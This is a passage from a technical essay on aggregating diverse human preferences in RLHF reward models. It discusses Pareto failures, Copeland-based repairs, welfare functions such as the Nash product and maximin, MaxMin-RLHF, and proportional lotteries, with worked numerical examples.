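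Hollender and Kraiczy's construction resembles a familiar statistical problem, in which two qualities occur together and a model attributes the effect to the wrong one. Two of the three raters want as much of the first feature as possible, and the third wants as much of the second. The responses lie along $d$ parallel lines, and on each line a gain of one unit in the first feature comes with a loss of two units in the second. The positions are chosen so that the formula $-x-y$, which penalises both features, gives exactly the scores that would be best if each response could be scored separately. These scores rise along each line as the first feature increases, because the second falls twice as fast. With $d+1$ responses on each line, no other polynomial of degree $d$ can match them. Hollender and Kraiczy then add a response that has slightly more of both features than an existing one. All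 three raters prefer the new response, but every best-fitting polynomial scores it lower.

Hollender and Kraiczy proved a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of $d$ units, for any $d \geq 2$. The units are ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, and the theorem limits how large the network's parameters can be. The result covers only the Pareto condition. They conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models.

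Each of these theorems shows that, for a reward model of a given size, there are responses that defeat it. If the responses are fixed first, a polynomial of high enough degree can give each one whatever score it needs, and the Pareto condition then holds among them. A developer with a very large reward model may therefore be close to the free-score case on the pairs that raters compared. Halpern and colleagues also note that many developers train the features along with the final weights, and that the linear model is a convenient special case. But free scores carry no information about new responses. A reward model is useful because it ties the scores of different responses together, and those ties let disputed comparisons affect unanimous ones.

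### Spreading the comparisons evenly

Hollender and Kraiczy's repair changes the training data but keeps the training method. In the example with P, Q and R, the only responses raters compared that differed mainly in sourcing were R and R′, and that difference was tiny. If raters had also compared two responses with a larger difference in sourcing, seven would have chosen the better-sourced one and the other three would have had no strong objection, so the reward model would have given sourcing some weight.

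Their theorem concerns an ideal version of this. A linear rater's preference between two responses depends only on the direction of the difference between their features. Suppose the comparisons cover all directions uniformly, and the two responses in each pair are always the same distance apart. Suppose also that at least two raters have different directions, and that the loss is convex, never decreasing, bounded below and increasing at zero. Then the best linear fit satisfies the Pareto condition for every possible pair of responses, including pairs that nobody compared. If $v_i$ is rater $i$'s weight vector and $x$ is a difference between two responses,

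$$\langle v_i,x\rangle>0\ \text{ for every rater } i\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\langle\theta,x\rangle>0.$$

The proof uses the fact that when comparisons cover all directions equally, the reward model's fit to each rater depends only on the length of $\theta$ and the angle between $\theta$ and that rater's weights. Suppose $\theta$ gets the order wrong for some direction $x$ that every rater prefers. Turning $\theta$ toward $x$ without changing its length brings it closer to every rater's direction. This improves the fit for all of them, so the original $\theta$ wasn't the best one. In the bluntness example, by the theorem, sourcing gets at least as much weight as bluntness, so the response at (−1, 2) would score above R.

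The assumption about distance is necessary. Hollender and Kraiczy give a case with two groups of raters in which the directions are uniform but responses differ more along some directions than others, and the Pareto condition fails again. A developer can fix this by rescaling every difference to length 1 before calculating the loss, which doesn't change any rater's preference. Uniform directions are harder to achieve, because a language model has thousands of features and its responses typically differ from one another in only a few ways. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest identifying the directions that dominate the data, giving the others more weight, and collecting new comparisons where reweighting isn't enough. They leave open how many comparisons a finite dataset would need.

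Even ideal data doesn't produce pairwise majority consistency, and they doubt that a reward model should have this property. Suppose the raters fall into two camps with different weights. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward model to adopt one camp's weights when that camp has 51% of the raters and to switch entirely to the other's when it has 49%. They suggest a compromise between the camps may be preferable in many applications. This matters more to a minority of raters than the Pareto guarantee does, because a compromise gives their preferences some influence on the scores, while adopting the majority's weights gives them none.

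### Writing unanimity into the rule

Ge and colleagues replaced the loss with a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. The rule fills the ranking one place at a time, using each response's Copeland score, which is its number of head-to-head wins. First place goes to the response with the highest score among those that some set of weights can put first. Second place goes to the highest-scoring remaining response that some set of weights can put second while keeping the first choice first, and so on. Every step uses only weights that rank each unanimous pair as the raters do. Such weights always exist, because any single rater's own weights qualify.

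A computer can find the ranking by solving a series of small linear programs, whose number grows with the square of the number of responses. The rule meets the Pareto condition by construction and also satisfies pairwise majority consistency. If more than half the raters put the same response first, that response wins. A winning response still wins if a rater ranks it higher.

Copeland respects unanimity in ordinary elections, but for linear reward models the unanimity requirement has to be added separately. Ge and colleagues proved that, with these models, any rule that uses only the majority's verdict on each pair must sometimes break the Pareto condition. Their proof uses nine responses described by four features. Eight of the responses have a single nonzero feature, set to either +1 or −1. The ninth, M, has a value of one fifth on every feature. Five raters compare the responses, and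 a majority prefers M to each of the others.

No linear reward model can put M first. M's score is one fifth of the sum of the four weights, so it is at most four fifths of the largest weight in absolute value. One of the single-feature responses scores that full value and so ranks above M. For each of the eight other candidates, Ge and colleagues found five raters who all prefer M to that candidate and who would produce the same majority verdicts. A rule based only on those verdicts gives the same ranking in all eight cases. Since that ranking places some candidate above M, in at least one case it contradicts the preference of all five raters.

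Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting a linear reward model guarantees pairwise majority consistency but not the Pareto condition, so the model can still overrule unanimous raters. The vote discards the information that a preference was unanimous, because votes of ten to zero and six to four produce the same label.

Ge and colleagues show that the new rule can fail separability, which requires that if two groups of raters each produce the same ranking, the combined group produces it too. In their example, a group of five raters and a group of three judge seven responses. The rule ranks response $a$ first and $b$ second for each group alone, but it ranks $b$ first when the developer pools all eight raters. They also tried a linear version of the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual votes. This version is separable but can violate the Pareto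 condition, and it stopped being separable when they required it to respect unanimity.

The rule also requires knowing which preferences are unanimous, but a typical rater compares only a few pairs. Ge and colleagues propose estimating the missing information from samples, or fitting a set of weights to each rater and deriving a full ranking from them. Either way, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimate. If the estimate treats a nearly unanimous preference as unanimous, the ranking would have to follow a preference that some raters oppose.

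### The repair doesn't reach the minority

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports a simulation of the six-response construction. It compared a linear Bradley–Terry fit with leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality over 30 random runs, with 5 to 2,000 comparisons per pair. With 2,000 comparisons per pair, the Bradley–Terry fit violated both the Pareto condition and pairwise majority consistency in every run. The modified Copeland rule met the Pareto condition in every run at every sample size.

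The simulation also recorded the worse-off group's utility from each method's top response. With enough data, both methods ranked P, the bluntest response, first, which gave the minority a utility of −2. The repair moved R′ above R near the bottom of the ranking, which did not change the minority's utility.

In the original ten-rater example, seven raters put A first, so the repaired rule's guarantee for majority favourites requires A to win, although the minority ranks it last.

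### When only one rater judges each pair

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation, based on how developers collect data, for why RLHF works as well as it does even though reward models can break such basic conditions. Developers usually pay only one person to judge each pair of responses, because paying a second would double the cost. Xiao and colleagues assume that exactly one rater judges each pair and that the reward model can give each response any score. Under these assumptions, they prove that standard training satisfies pairwise majority consistency and gives the highest score to any response that beats all the others.

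The result follows from the link between Bradley–Terry and Borda. When each pair has one label, a response's Borda score is the number of comparisons it won, which is also its Copeland score. The two voting rules then give the same ranking, so standard training follows majority preferences in the same way Copeland does.

But if each pair gets only one label, the majority label is one person's opinion. Suppose a developer draws a rater at random for each pair in the ten-rater example. A beats each of the other three responses by seven raters to three, but the chance that A wins all three recorded comparisons is only $0.7^3$, or about 34%. If a single rater ranks all four responses, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT, there is a 30% chance that the ranking comes from a minority rater and has A at the bottom. Standard training would reproduce that ranking. The theorem shows that the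 scores follow the labels when the labels are consistent, but whether they follow the majority of raters depends on who supplied the labels. Over many prompts, the reward model's shared features average the different raters together, and the model can no longer set each response's score independently.

Xiao and colleagues also prove that training on one label per pair can break the Pareto condition. Their example has three responses and three labels that form a cycle, in which the first response beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. The fitted scores are all equal, although every comparison of the first two responses favours the first. This failure is much weaker than the one Ge and colleagues found, because the "unanimous" preference comes from a single label and no ranking could agree with all three labels. When developers have several labels per pair,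 Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing them with the majority preference before fitting. If each response's score can be set freely and every rater gives a complete ranking, this method meets the Pareto condition and follows majorities, but the same majority-vote step fails for linear reward models.

### Unanimity is rare among people

One might object that none of this matters because large groups almost never agree completely. Suppose each rater independently has a 95% chance of preferring one response to another. Ten raters will all prefer it about 60% of the time, and forty raters only 13%. With thousands of raters, a single careless click breaks unanimity, and the Pareto condition then doesn't constrain how the two responses are ranked.

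Halpern and colleagues accept that perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice, but reply that it is the strongest signal of consensus raters can give. The same mechanism also overrules raters who are nearly unanimous, and near-unanimity is common enough to matter. In the example with R and R′, the fitted weights change gradually as the shares of raters change. If one rater in a thousand preferred R, the Pareto condition would no longer apply, but the reward model would still rank R first even though the other 999 preferred R′.

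Another answer from Hollender and Kraiczy is to treat principles, rather than raters, as the voters. Each principle's vote goes to whichever response satisfies it better. Anthropic has asked raters to judge responses by explicit principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and later developed Constitutional AI, in which a written list of principles guides the comparisons. With only three principles as voters, unanimity is no longer rare. Even if each vote were a coin toss, all three would agree on a quarter of the pairs. A principle is also more likely than a person's whole taste to correspond to a fixed direction in a model's features, although this is still a simplifying assumption. The theorem then means that a reward model trained on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness can score a response above one that is more helpful, more honest and less harmful.

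That would be a serious defect, but a different one from overruling ten people, because a principle can't be badly off or consent to anything. When the voters are principles, the case for the Pareto condition is that none of the developer's stated aims supports the lower-ranked response. Satisfying the condition then shows that training has respected the principles, but not that the raters or users accept them. Halpern and colleagues observe that a constitution itself combines different people's views, so writing one raises the same problem of disagreement. A minority that objects to one of the principles gains nothing from a reward model that applies them all consistently.

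### What a measurement would require

The theorems establish that training can overrule unanimous raters, but neither they nor the simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* measures how often this happens in deployed reward models. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and say that they weren't trying to outperform existing methods. Hollender and Kraiczy placed the responses in their cases by hand, and the simulation used artificial voters in the same arrangement.

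A developer could measure how often a reward model overrules unanimous raters by having several raters from each relevant group judge the same pairs, instead of the usual one rater per pair. The developer would then keep the pairs on which everyone agreed and count how often the model scores the rejected response higher. The developer should count pairs from the training data separately from new ones, because a reward model can misjudge a new pair simply by predicting imperfectly, even if all raters have identical tastes. A reversed preference on a training pair is closer to the failure in the theorem, particularly if it disappears when the developer retrains the model without the disputed comparisons.

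## Welfare functions that choose among efficient outcomes

A developer who repairs the reward model still has to choose among the three efficient responses, A, B and C. A common view is that the Pareto condition is correct but incomplete, and that the developer needs a principle of fairness to make the choice. Economists usually write such a principle as a welfare function, a formula that combines the raters' utilities into one number to maximise.

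### Sum, product and lowest utility

The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the raters' utilities. The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies them instead. Maximin looks only at the lowest one:

$$\sum_i u_i,\qquad \prod_i u_i,\qquad \min_i u_i.$$

| Response | Each of 7 majority raters | Each of 3 minority raters | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 73 | 10.0 million | 1 |
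| B | 2 | 9 | 41 | 0.1 million | 2 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 67 | 177.9 million | 6 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 57 | 35.0 million | 5 |

Maximising the sum selects A because moving from C to A gives the majority more in total than it takes from the minority. Maximising the product selects C because the product depends on proportional changes, and the same move raises each majority rater's utility by 43% while cutting each minority rater's by 83%. Maximin also selects C because it gives every rater at least 6.

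Halpern and colleagues use two responses to show the difference between comparing the sum of utilities and comparing their product. The first response gives every rater a utility of 2, and the second gives half the raters 3 and the other half 1. The sums are equal, but the first response has the higher product (4 versus 3 with two raters).

These rules are points on a continuous scale. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, use a family of welfare functions for $M$ people with positive utilities,

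$$W_\alpha(u)=\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}u_i^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha},\qquad \alpha\le 1.$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the average, which ranks responses as the sum does. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the formula approaches the $M$th root of the Nash product, and as $\alpha$ falls without limit, it approaches the lowest utility. In the ten-rater example, A wins when $\alpha$ is above about 0.67, and C wins below that, so a developer can protect the minority here without using maximin. But only $\alpha=1$ fits Harsanyi's theorem, so a developer who applies any other value to expected utilities has to give up one of Harsanyi's assumptions about lotteries.

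### Ties under maximin

Maximizing the sum of the raters' utilities always selects an efficient response, because making one rater better off and nobody worse off raises the sum. The same is true of the product when all utilities are positive. If one rater's utility is zero for every response, the product is zero whatever the others get.

Maximin can permit an inefficient response when two responses have the same lowest utility. Suppose a new response, F, gives each majority rater 8 and each minority rater 6. F is better than C for seven raters and worse for none, but the lowest utility is 6 for both, so maximin permits either. Maximin still meets the Pareto condition, because if every rater strictly prefers one response to another, the preferred response has a higher minimum utility.

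Leximin fixes this by comparing the lowest utilities first, then the second-lowest if those are equal, and so on. C and F tie on their three lowest utilities, and leximin ranks F higher because its fourth-lowest utility is 8 and C's is 7. Leximin always selects an efficient response. If one response is better than another for somebody and worse for nobody, its sorted utilities are at least as high at every position and higher at some position, so leximin ranks it higher.

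Leximin still lets a tiny gain for the worst-off rater outweigh any loss to people who are better off. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) uses a less extreme rule, the generalised Gini welfare function, for systems with several objectives, such as the interests of different users. Siddique, Li and Cao warn that maximising only the lowest utility often gives inefficient results. Their function sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and takes a weighted sum, with every weight positive and the largest on the lowest utility. With weights of 10 for the worst-off rater, 9 for the next and so on down to 1, C scores 358, A 307, D 303 and B 152.

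This rule guarantees efficiency because all its weights are positive. The weights also decrease, so the rule satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, which favours moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one, provided the transfer doesn't exceed the gap between them. The sum of utilities, by contrast, stays the same after such a transfer.

### What the rules assume about comparing people

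Comparisons record only rankings, so multiplying all of the minority's utilities by 10, or adding 7 to each, would leave every comparison in the example unchanged. But either change would alter which response wins.

| Minority's utilities | Highest sum | Highest product | Highest minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | A | C | C |
| Multiplied by 10 | B | C | A |
| Raised by 7 | A | A | A |

A developer who uses the sum must assume that one point means the same amount of benefit to every rater. The sum doesn't need a common zero, because adding 7 to all of one rater's utilities raises every outcome's total by 7, so the ranking stays the same. The product works even if raters use different units, but each rater's zero must be a meaningful baseline. Maximin requires comparing raters' levels, such as judging whether a rater at 5 is worse off than another at 6, but not comparing their gains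 and losses.

Zhong and colleagues use the Nash product as their main example, partly because a party can't dominate it by having utilities on a larger scale. The product still depends on where zero is set, and a Bradley–Terry fit doesn't determine this because it depends only on differences between scores. They therefore add a constant to every score to keep all utilities positive, and they acknowledge that a different constant can lead to a different model. In the ten-rater example, adding 10 to everybody's utilities changes the winner from C to A, whose product is now 1.70 trillion against 1.68 trillion for C.

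The Nash bargaining solution, which they also describe, subtracts each person's baseline utility before multiplying, and considers only outcomes that leave everyone better off than the baseline. The result no longer depends on the units or zero point of anyone's utility scale. But it does depend on the baseline, so the problem of the starting point returns. Only C qualifies if the baseline is D, and no response qualifies if it is A, because the majority can't do better than A.

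### Fitting a separate reward for each party

To apply any of these rules, a developer has to keep track of who made each comparison. Zhong and colleagues use the word "party" for a rater, or a group of raters, whose preferences persist across prompts. In their introductory example, two equally large groups rank three responses in opposite orders, with utilities of 1, ½ and 0 from first place to last. Pooled comparisons split evenly on every pair, so a single reward model scores all three responses equally. If the developer fits a reward for each group, the product and maximin rules both select the middle response, which gives everyone ½, while the sum is the same for all three.

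Their method first estimates a set of feature weights for each party. Most parties supply too few comparisons to determine thousands of weights, so the method assumes that each party's weights combine a small number $r$ of shared patterns, which it learns from all the parties' data together. It then scores each candidate model by the lowest welfare consistent with the remaining uncertainty about the parties' weights, and picks the model with the highest score. This prevents the method from choosing a model because of an optimistic guess about a party with little data.

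With $n$ comparisons per party, $M$ parties and $d$ features, the error in each party's estimated weights is, up to a constant and with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(r^2+\frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M}+\log\frac{M}{\delta}\Big)}.$$

Fitting each party alone would replace the expression in the large brackets with roughly $d$. For $d = 1{,}000$ features, five shared patterns and a 5% chance of failure, the expression is about 210 with 1,000 parties and about 1,760 with 100. These figures are rough because the bound leaves out constants, but they suggest that sharing data helps only when there are many parties.

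The shortfall in welfare is at most this error times a factor that is large when few of the comparisons include responses like those the best model would give. The bound is the same whether welfare is the sum of utilities, their product or the lowest one, so judged by this bound, a fairer rule needs no more data than the sum.

Zhong and colleagues also prove approximate Pareto efficiency for the product. No alternative leaves every party at least as well off while multiplying some party's utility by $1+\tau$ or more. The bound on $\tau$ halves when each party supplies four times as many comparisons, but it includes an extra factor of $M$, so the guarantee weakens as parties join. The guarantee assumes that the developer knows which party each person belongs to, that utilities are linear in the features, and that everyone answers honestly.

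Zhong and colleagues tested the method on an artificial problem with three prompts, nine responses and 24 parties in three clusters. The method came closer to the highest possible Nash welfare than fitting a model to each party alone or to everyone's pooled data. The pooled models still fell well short with 3,000 comparisons per party, even when every party had equal total weight. This supports the argument that pooling loses information that more data can't restore. The experiment provides little evidence about language models, and Zhong and colleagues list scalable methods as an open problem.

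How the parties are defined can matter as much as the welfare function. If the ten raters form two parties of equal weight, the parties' utilities sum to 13 for C and 11 for each of the other responses, so even the utilitarian rule picks C. Each minority rater then counts 7/3 as much as a majority rater. Zhong and colleagues take the parties and their weights as given.

Grouping also affects the estimated utilities. The fitted reward doesn't show whether a group's members disagree with each other or are each undecided, so disagreement within a group looks like a weak preference.

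In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) let each rater spread probability over the candidate answers, rather than just choose one, to show how much they like each. They combine these distributions directly, and prove that under a standard extension of the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options, the result is the same as if they had combined the raters' rewards using rules that satisfy six axioms from social choice theory.

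### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) apply maximin to language models in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They first prove what they call an impossibility result for training on a single reward. It sets a lower bound, for each group, on the gap between the trained model and the model that would be best for that group alone. The bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the raters shrinks.

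"Impossibility" overstates the problem with single rewards, because any one model will fall short of somebody's ideal if groups want different things. In the ten-rater example, C is three points below each group's favourite. The theorem is more useful for showing which group falls further short of its ideal. If two groups make up 80% and 20% of the raters, the guaranteed gap is four times as large for the smaller group.

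Their method doesn't require group labels for raters, but the developer chooses the number of groups. It starts with one reward model per group, assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's comparisons, and refits each reward model to its assigned raters. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments settle. Then, at each step of training the language model, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model to raise that group's reward. The worst-off group can change during training, and the result can be a mixture. In the ten-rater example, without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal solution would give C seven times in eight and B otherwise, for an expected utility of 6.375 to every rater.

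Finding the worst-off group requires comparing reward levels across groups, but Bradley–Terry fitting does not determine each reward model's zero point. The developer has to set it, and a shift of 7 points can change the winner, as the table of rescaled utilities shows.

In a small experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, 80% of simulated raters preferred film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% preferred short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but wordy text, while MaxMin-RLHF produced text that was both positive and short. But these preferences hardly conflict, because each group cared little about the other's criterion, so a short, positive review suits both. The experiment shows that the method can find a response that both groups like, but it does not show how the method divides losses when no such response exists.

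The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, and GPT-4 simulated the raters. When the two groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted the first group's preferences with 66.8% accuracy and the second's with 70.4%. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy was 71.6% for that group and 42.0% for the minority, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Chakraborty and colleagues then trained language models and asked GPT-4 how often each group would prefer the trained models' answers to those of the original Tulu2-7B. Each cell gives the win rates for the first and second group, in per cent.

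| Training method | First pair of groups | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Single reward, groups equal in size | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Single reward, first group ten times larger | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

Compared with single-reward training on the lopsided data, MaxMin-RLHF raised the second group's win rate by 10 to 15 points, with no visible loss for the first group. But its clustering step learned from evenly divided groups, so the middle row is the closer comparison. There the second group gained only 2 to 8 points. Much of the larger gain may therefore come from having enough data about the minority, regardless of the welfare function. The evaluation used 50 prompts. If each prompt counted once, a single win rate would have a standard error of about 7 points, so the consistent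 direction across the three pairs is better evidence than any one difference.

*MPO* (2025) criticises MaxMin-RLHF for being unstable when objectives compete, and computationally demanding because it needs several reward models and repeated reinforcement learning. It proposes combining models already trained for different preferences.

### One comparison per rater hides the strength of preferences

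Halpern and colleagues explain that no method can compute an egalitarian welfare function from one comparison per rater, however many raters take part. Suppose half the raters choose one response and half choose the other. They might all be nearly indifferent and answer almost at random, or they might divide into two camps with strong opposing preferences. The data are the same in both cases, but a developer who wants to protect people from bad outcomes needs to tell them apart, because only the second case leaves half the raters badly off whichever response is chosen.

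A second comparison from the same rater can distinguish the two cases. Suppose each rater judges the same kind of choice twice, and rater $i$ picks the first option with probability $p_i$ each time. The two answers agree with probability

$$p_i^2+(1-p_i)^2=\tfrac12+2\big(p_i-\tfrac12\big)^2.$$

When asked to make the same comparison twice, an indifferent rater gives the same answer half the time. If the two camps have utility gaps of 2 points in opposite directions, each rater gives the same answer 79% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. The average rate at which raters repeat their answers therefore measures how far their preferences are from an even split.

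*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) proves general results of this kind for raters whose utilities are linear in the features of a response. In that setting, one comparison per rater is enough to find the response with the highest total utility, but not to measure how unequally utilities are spread. Two comparisons per rater, or one graded comparison that also records how much better the preferred response is, identify the whole distribution of raters' preferences, so the developer can apply any welfare function.

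The raters in this analysis always pick the response with the higher utility, so asking the same question twice would add no information. The two comparisons therefore have to differ, and both the inference from them and the positive result about the sum depend on the assumed link between features and utilities. Without such structure, Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof still applies, and comparisons can't always reveal even the response with the highest average utility.

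Halpern and colleagues report how large the worst-case loss in average utility can be for methods that use one comparison per rater. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a rater prefers one response to another with probability $\sigma(\eta\,\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in utility and $\eta$ measures how reliably small differences affect choices. When $\eta$ is large, for any such method there is some population in which the best response has at least about $\eta/2$ times the average utility of the response the method chooses. Typical losses may be far smaller.

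Developers could often collect the missing information cheaply. Each ranking that OpenAI collected for InstructGPT, for instance, already contained several comparisons by one person. Standard training discards the fact that they came from the same person, because the Bradley–Terry loss treats each comparison separately. Halpern and colleagues mention other ways to collect this information, such as asking raters to pick the best of three responses or recording how long they take to decide.

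*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines a further complication, forced choices. A rater who considers two responses equally good may still have to pick one, so the data record a preference that doesn't exist. An even split may come from lasting differences between raters, hidden ties, or both. Letting raters declare a tie would help distinguish these cases.

Richer data don't make different people's utilities comparable. One rater's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", and a rater who answers consistently may be more careful rather than more affected by the outcome. The Bradley–Terry model puts everyone on one scale by assuming that they all make equally noisy choices. That assumption is a judgment about how much each person counts, and the developer has to defend it.

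### Can a very small group dictate?

Maximin ignores how many people gain or lose. If the minority were one rater in a million, with the same utilities as before, maximin would still choose C over A, taking 3 points from each of the others to give that rater 5. The sum switches from C to A once the minority falls below 37.5% of the raters, and the product switches at about 17%.

Someone could answer that this rater isn't a dictator, because a dictator would get B, which is worth 9 to them. Maximin rejects B because it would leave everyone else at 2, and the rule gives the worst-off person priority only while they remain the worst off.

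That reply fails when one person is hard to please. Suppose an eleventh rater joins the original ten, with utilities of 0.1 for A, 0.4 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.3 for D. This rater is the worst off whatever the model does, so maximin picks their favourite, B. Seven people drop from 7 to 2 so that one can gain 0.2. Leximin gives the same result.

Measuring welfare by group, as MaxMin-RLHF does, reduces the influence of lone raters because clustering puts each of them in a group with others. But if the developer allows too few groups, clustering can also merge a small minority with distinctive needs into a larger group, so that the minority's welfare is not measured separately.

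Another answer is to compromise between the average and the worst case. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) concedes that focusing on the worst-off group can harm average performance. It proposes minimising

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g+\chi\max_g L_g,$$

where $L_g$ is the training loss on group $g$'s comparisons, $\mu_g$ is the group's weight and $\chi$ sets the emphasis on the worst case. If we blend average and lowest utility in the same way for the original ten raters, C beats A once $\chi$ exceeds about 0.11, so a little concern for the worst-off is enough.

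Loss is an imperfect substitute for utility, though. A group that answers at random has an average loss of at least 0.69 per comparison whatever the model predicts, while a group with firm preferences may have a loss near zero. The formula can concentrate on people who don't care much, because their answers are hard to predict.

The blend also handles the eleventh rater badly. With $\chi=0.5$, A now beats C by 3.37 to 3.15, because the hard-to-please rater sets the minimum and the three minority raters count only through the average. The generalised Gini function, with weights running from 11 down to 1, still chooses C, which scores about 360 against 308 for A, 306 for D and 156 for B. The product also chooses C. Both rules respond to everyone who is badly off, so one extreme case can't hide or override the others. They are therefore better candidates than maximin for protecting a minority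 of raters, provided the utilities are comparable in the way each rule requires.

Raters can also exploit these rules by exaggerating. If a majority rater in the original ten claims that A is worth 10 and everything else 0.5, maximin switches from C to A. The product also switches if the rater lowers the 0.5 to 0.1. The sum is harder to move. On a scale from 0 to 10, one minority rater can't shift it from A to C by exaggerating, but two can. Zhong and colleagues assume honest answers and cite a 2025 proof by Kleine Buening and others that methods like theirs can reward dishonesty. Park and colleagues designed a mechanism that imposes costs on raters based on their reports, so that telling the truth is each rater's best choice. Their proof assumes that raters care only about those costs and how close the combined opinion comes to their own.

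## Proportional shares, lotteries and vetoes for minorities

How a welfare function treats a minority depends on utilities that comparisons don't record. On another view, a minority is owed influence in proportion to its size. If three raters in ten want one thing and seven want another, the three should determine about three tenths of the outcome, whether or not anyone can measure how much they care. Proportional representation applies the same idea to parliamentary seats, but a prompt gets only one response. A developer can still divide influence over that response, either by holding a lottery in which each group's favourite has a probability proportional to the group's size or by letting each group veto a proportional share of the options.

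### A share of the probability

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the probabilities of its responses can be divided among groups of raters, as seats are divided among parties. The simplest method is random dictatorship, which draws a rater at random and gives that rater's favourite response. In the ten-rater example, it produces A 70% of the time and B 30%. Each minority rater's expected utility is 3.4, compared with 1 if the model always produces A.

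Standard training does nothing like this. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* considers two responses that split the raters almost evenly. Without the penalty for drifting from the starting model, training puts all the probability on whichever response is slightly more popular, and a tiny shift in opinion reverses the result. The paper proposes an axiom called population-proportional alignment to prevent this. If $w_y$ is the share of raters who rank response $y$ first and $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model produces it, the axiom requires

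$$\frac{\pi(y)}{w_y}\ge\alpha$$

for every response that somebody ranks first, where $\alpha$ is greater than 0, at most 1, and may depend on the preference profile. Random dictatorship achieves $\alpha=1$. Even a very small $\alpha$ forbids the model from shutting out any group's favourite completely.

A second axiom limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. It caps the probability of the group's favourite at $\gamma_1 w_y+\gamma_2$, where $\gamma_1$ is positive and the two constants sum to 1. A group can therefore guarantee its favourite only if it contains every rater.

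Random dictatorship requires knowing each rater's first choice, which pooled comparisons don't reveal. Suppose four raters rank the responses A, C, D, B, three rank them A, B, C, D, and three rank them C, D, B, A. Every pair splits as in the original example. A beats every other response by seven to three, C and D beat B by seven to three, and all ten raters prefer C to D. But three raters now put C first, and nobody puts B first. An algorithm given only the percentages can't determine whether the minority's favourite is B or C.

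The percentages do set an upper limit on each response's share of first choices. Only 30% of raters prefer C to A, so at most 30% can rank C first. In general, the limit $u_y$ is the smallest share of raters who prefer $y$ to any one alternative. The limits are 0.7 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.3 for C and 0 for D. The paper's algorithm makes each response's probability proportional to its limit:

$$\pi(y)=\frac{u_y}{\sum_{y'}u_{y'}}.$$

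This gives A 54% of the time and B and C 23% each. The majority's expected utility is about 7.5 and the minority's is 4.0.

Each favourite is guaranteed at least $1/\sum_y u_y$ of its proportional share, which is 77% here. A developer can calculate this guarantee in advance from the comparisons, but it can be weak. If every pair splits evenly, half the raters might rank one response first while the other half rank it last, and the developer could not tell from the comparisons. So no algorithm that uses only comparisons can always guarantee more than $2/M$ of a proportional share with $M$ responses, which is a tenth when there are 20.

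The limit on manipulation doesn't protect compromises. If the seven majority raters pretend to rank B second, no reported ranking puts C above B, so C's limit drops to zero and the model produces A 70% of the time and B 30%. The majority gains slightly, from about 7.5 to 7.6, while the minority falls from 4.0 to 3.4. A's probability stays within the axiom's bound throughout.

The paper tests the algorithm on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people. RLHF's choices beat a randomly chosen film in 78% of comparisons, but some people's favourites never appeared. The algorithm's choices won only 60%, but even the worst-served favourite got 49% of its proportional share. Some loss was inevitable because the win rate measures how many people prefer the result, so giving any probability to a minority's favourite lowers it.

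The evidence from language models is more limited, and the paper presents it as initial. In a test with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and two simulated groups making up 80% and 20% of raters, the worse-served group got 50% of its share when the groups disagreed about friendliness, against 38% under direct preference optimization. When they disagreed about how expert an answer should be, the figures were 14% and 13%. GPT-4.1 both supplied the comparisons and classified the trained model's responses. In any deployment, each group's share would be its share of the raters, which would match its share of the public only if the developer weighted the raters accordingly.

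### Maximal lotteries follow the majority

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and others proposed in 2023, also trains a model to randomise, but only in some circumstances. It sets up a game between two models. Each produces a response, and a randomly drawn rater picks the better one. Training looks for a model that no opponent can beat more than half the time:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\sum_{y,y'}\pi(y)\,\pi'(y')\,P(y\succ y'),$$

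where $P(y\succ y')$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $y'$, and a response ties with itself. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, proved that the solution is a maximal lottery, a voting rule from the 1960s, provided that indifferent raters choose at random.

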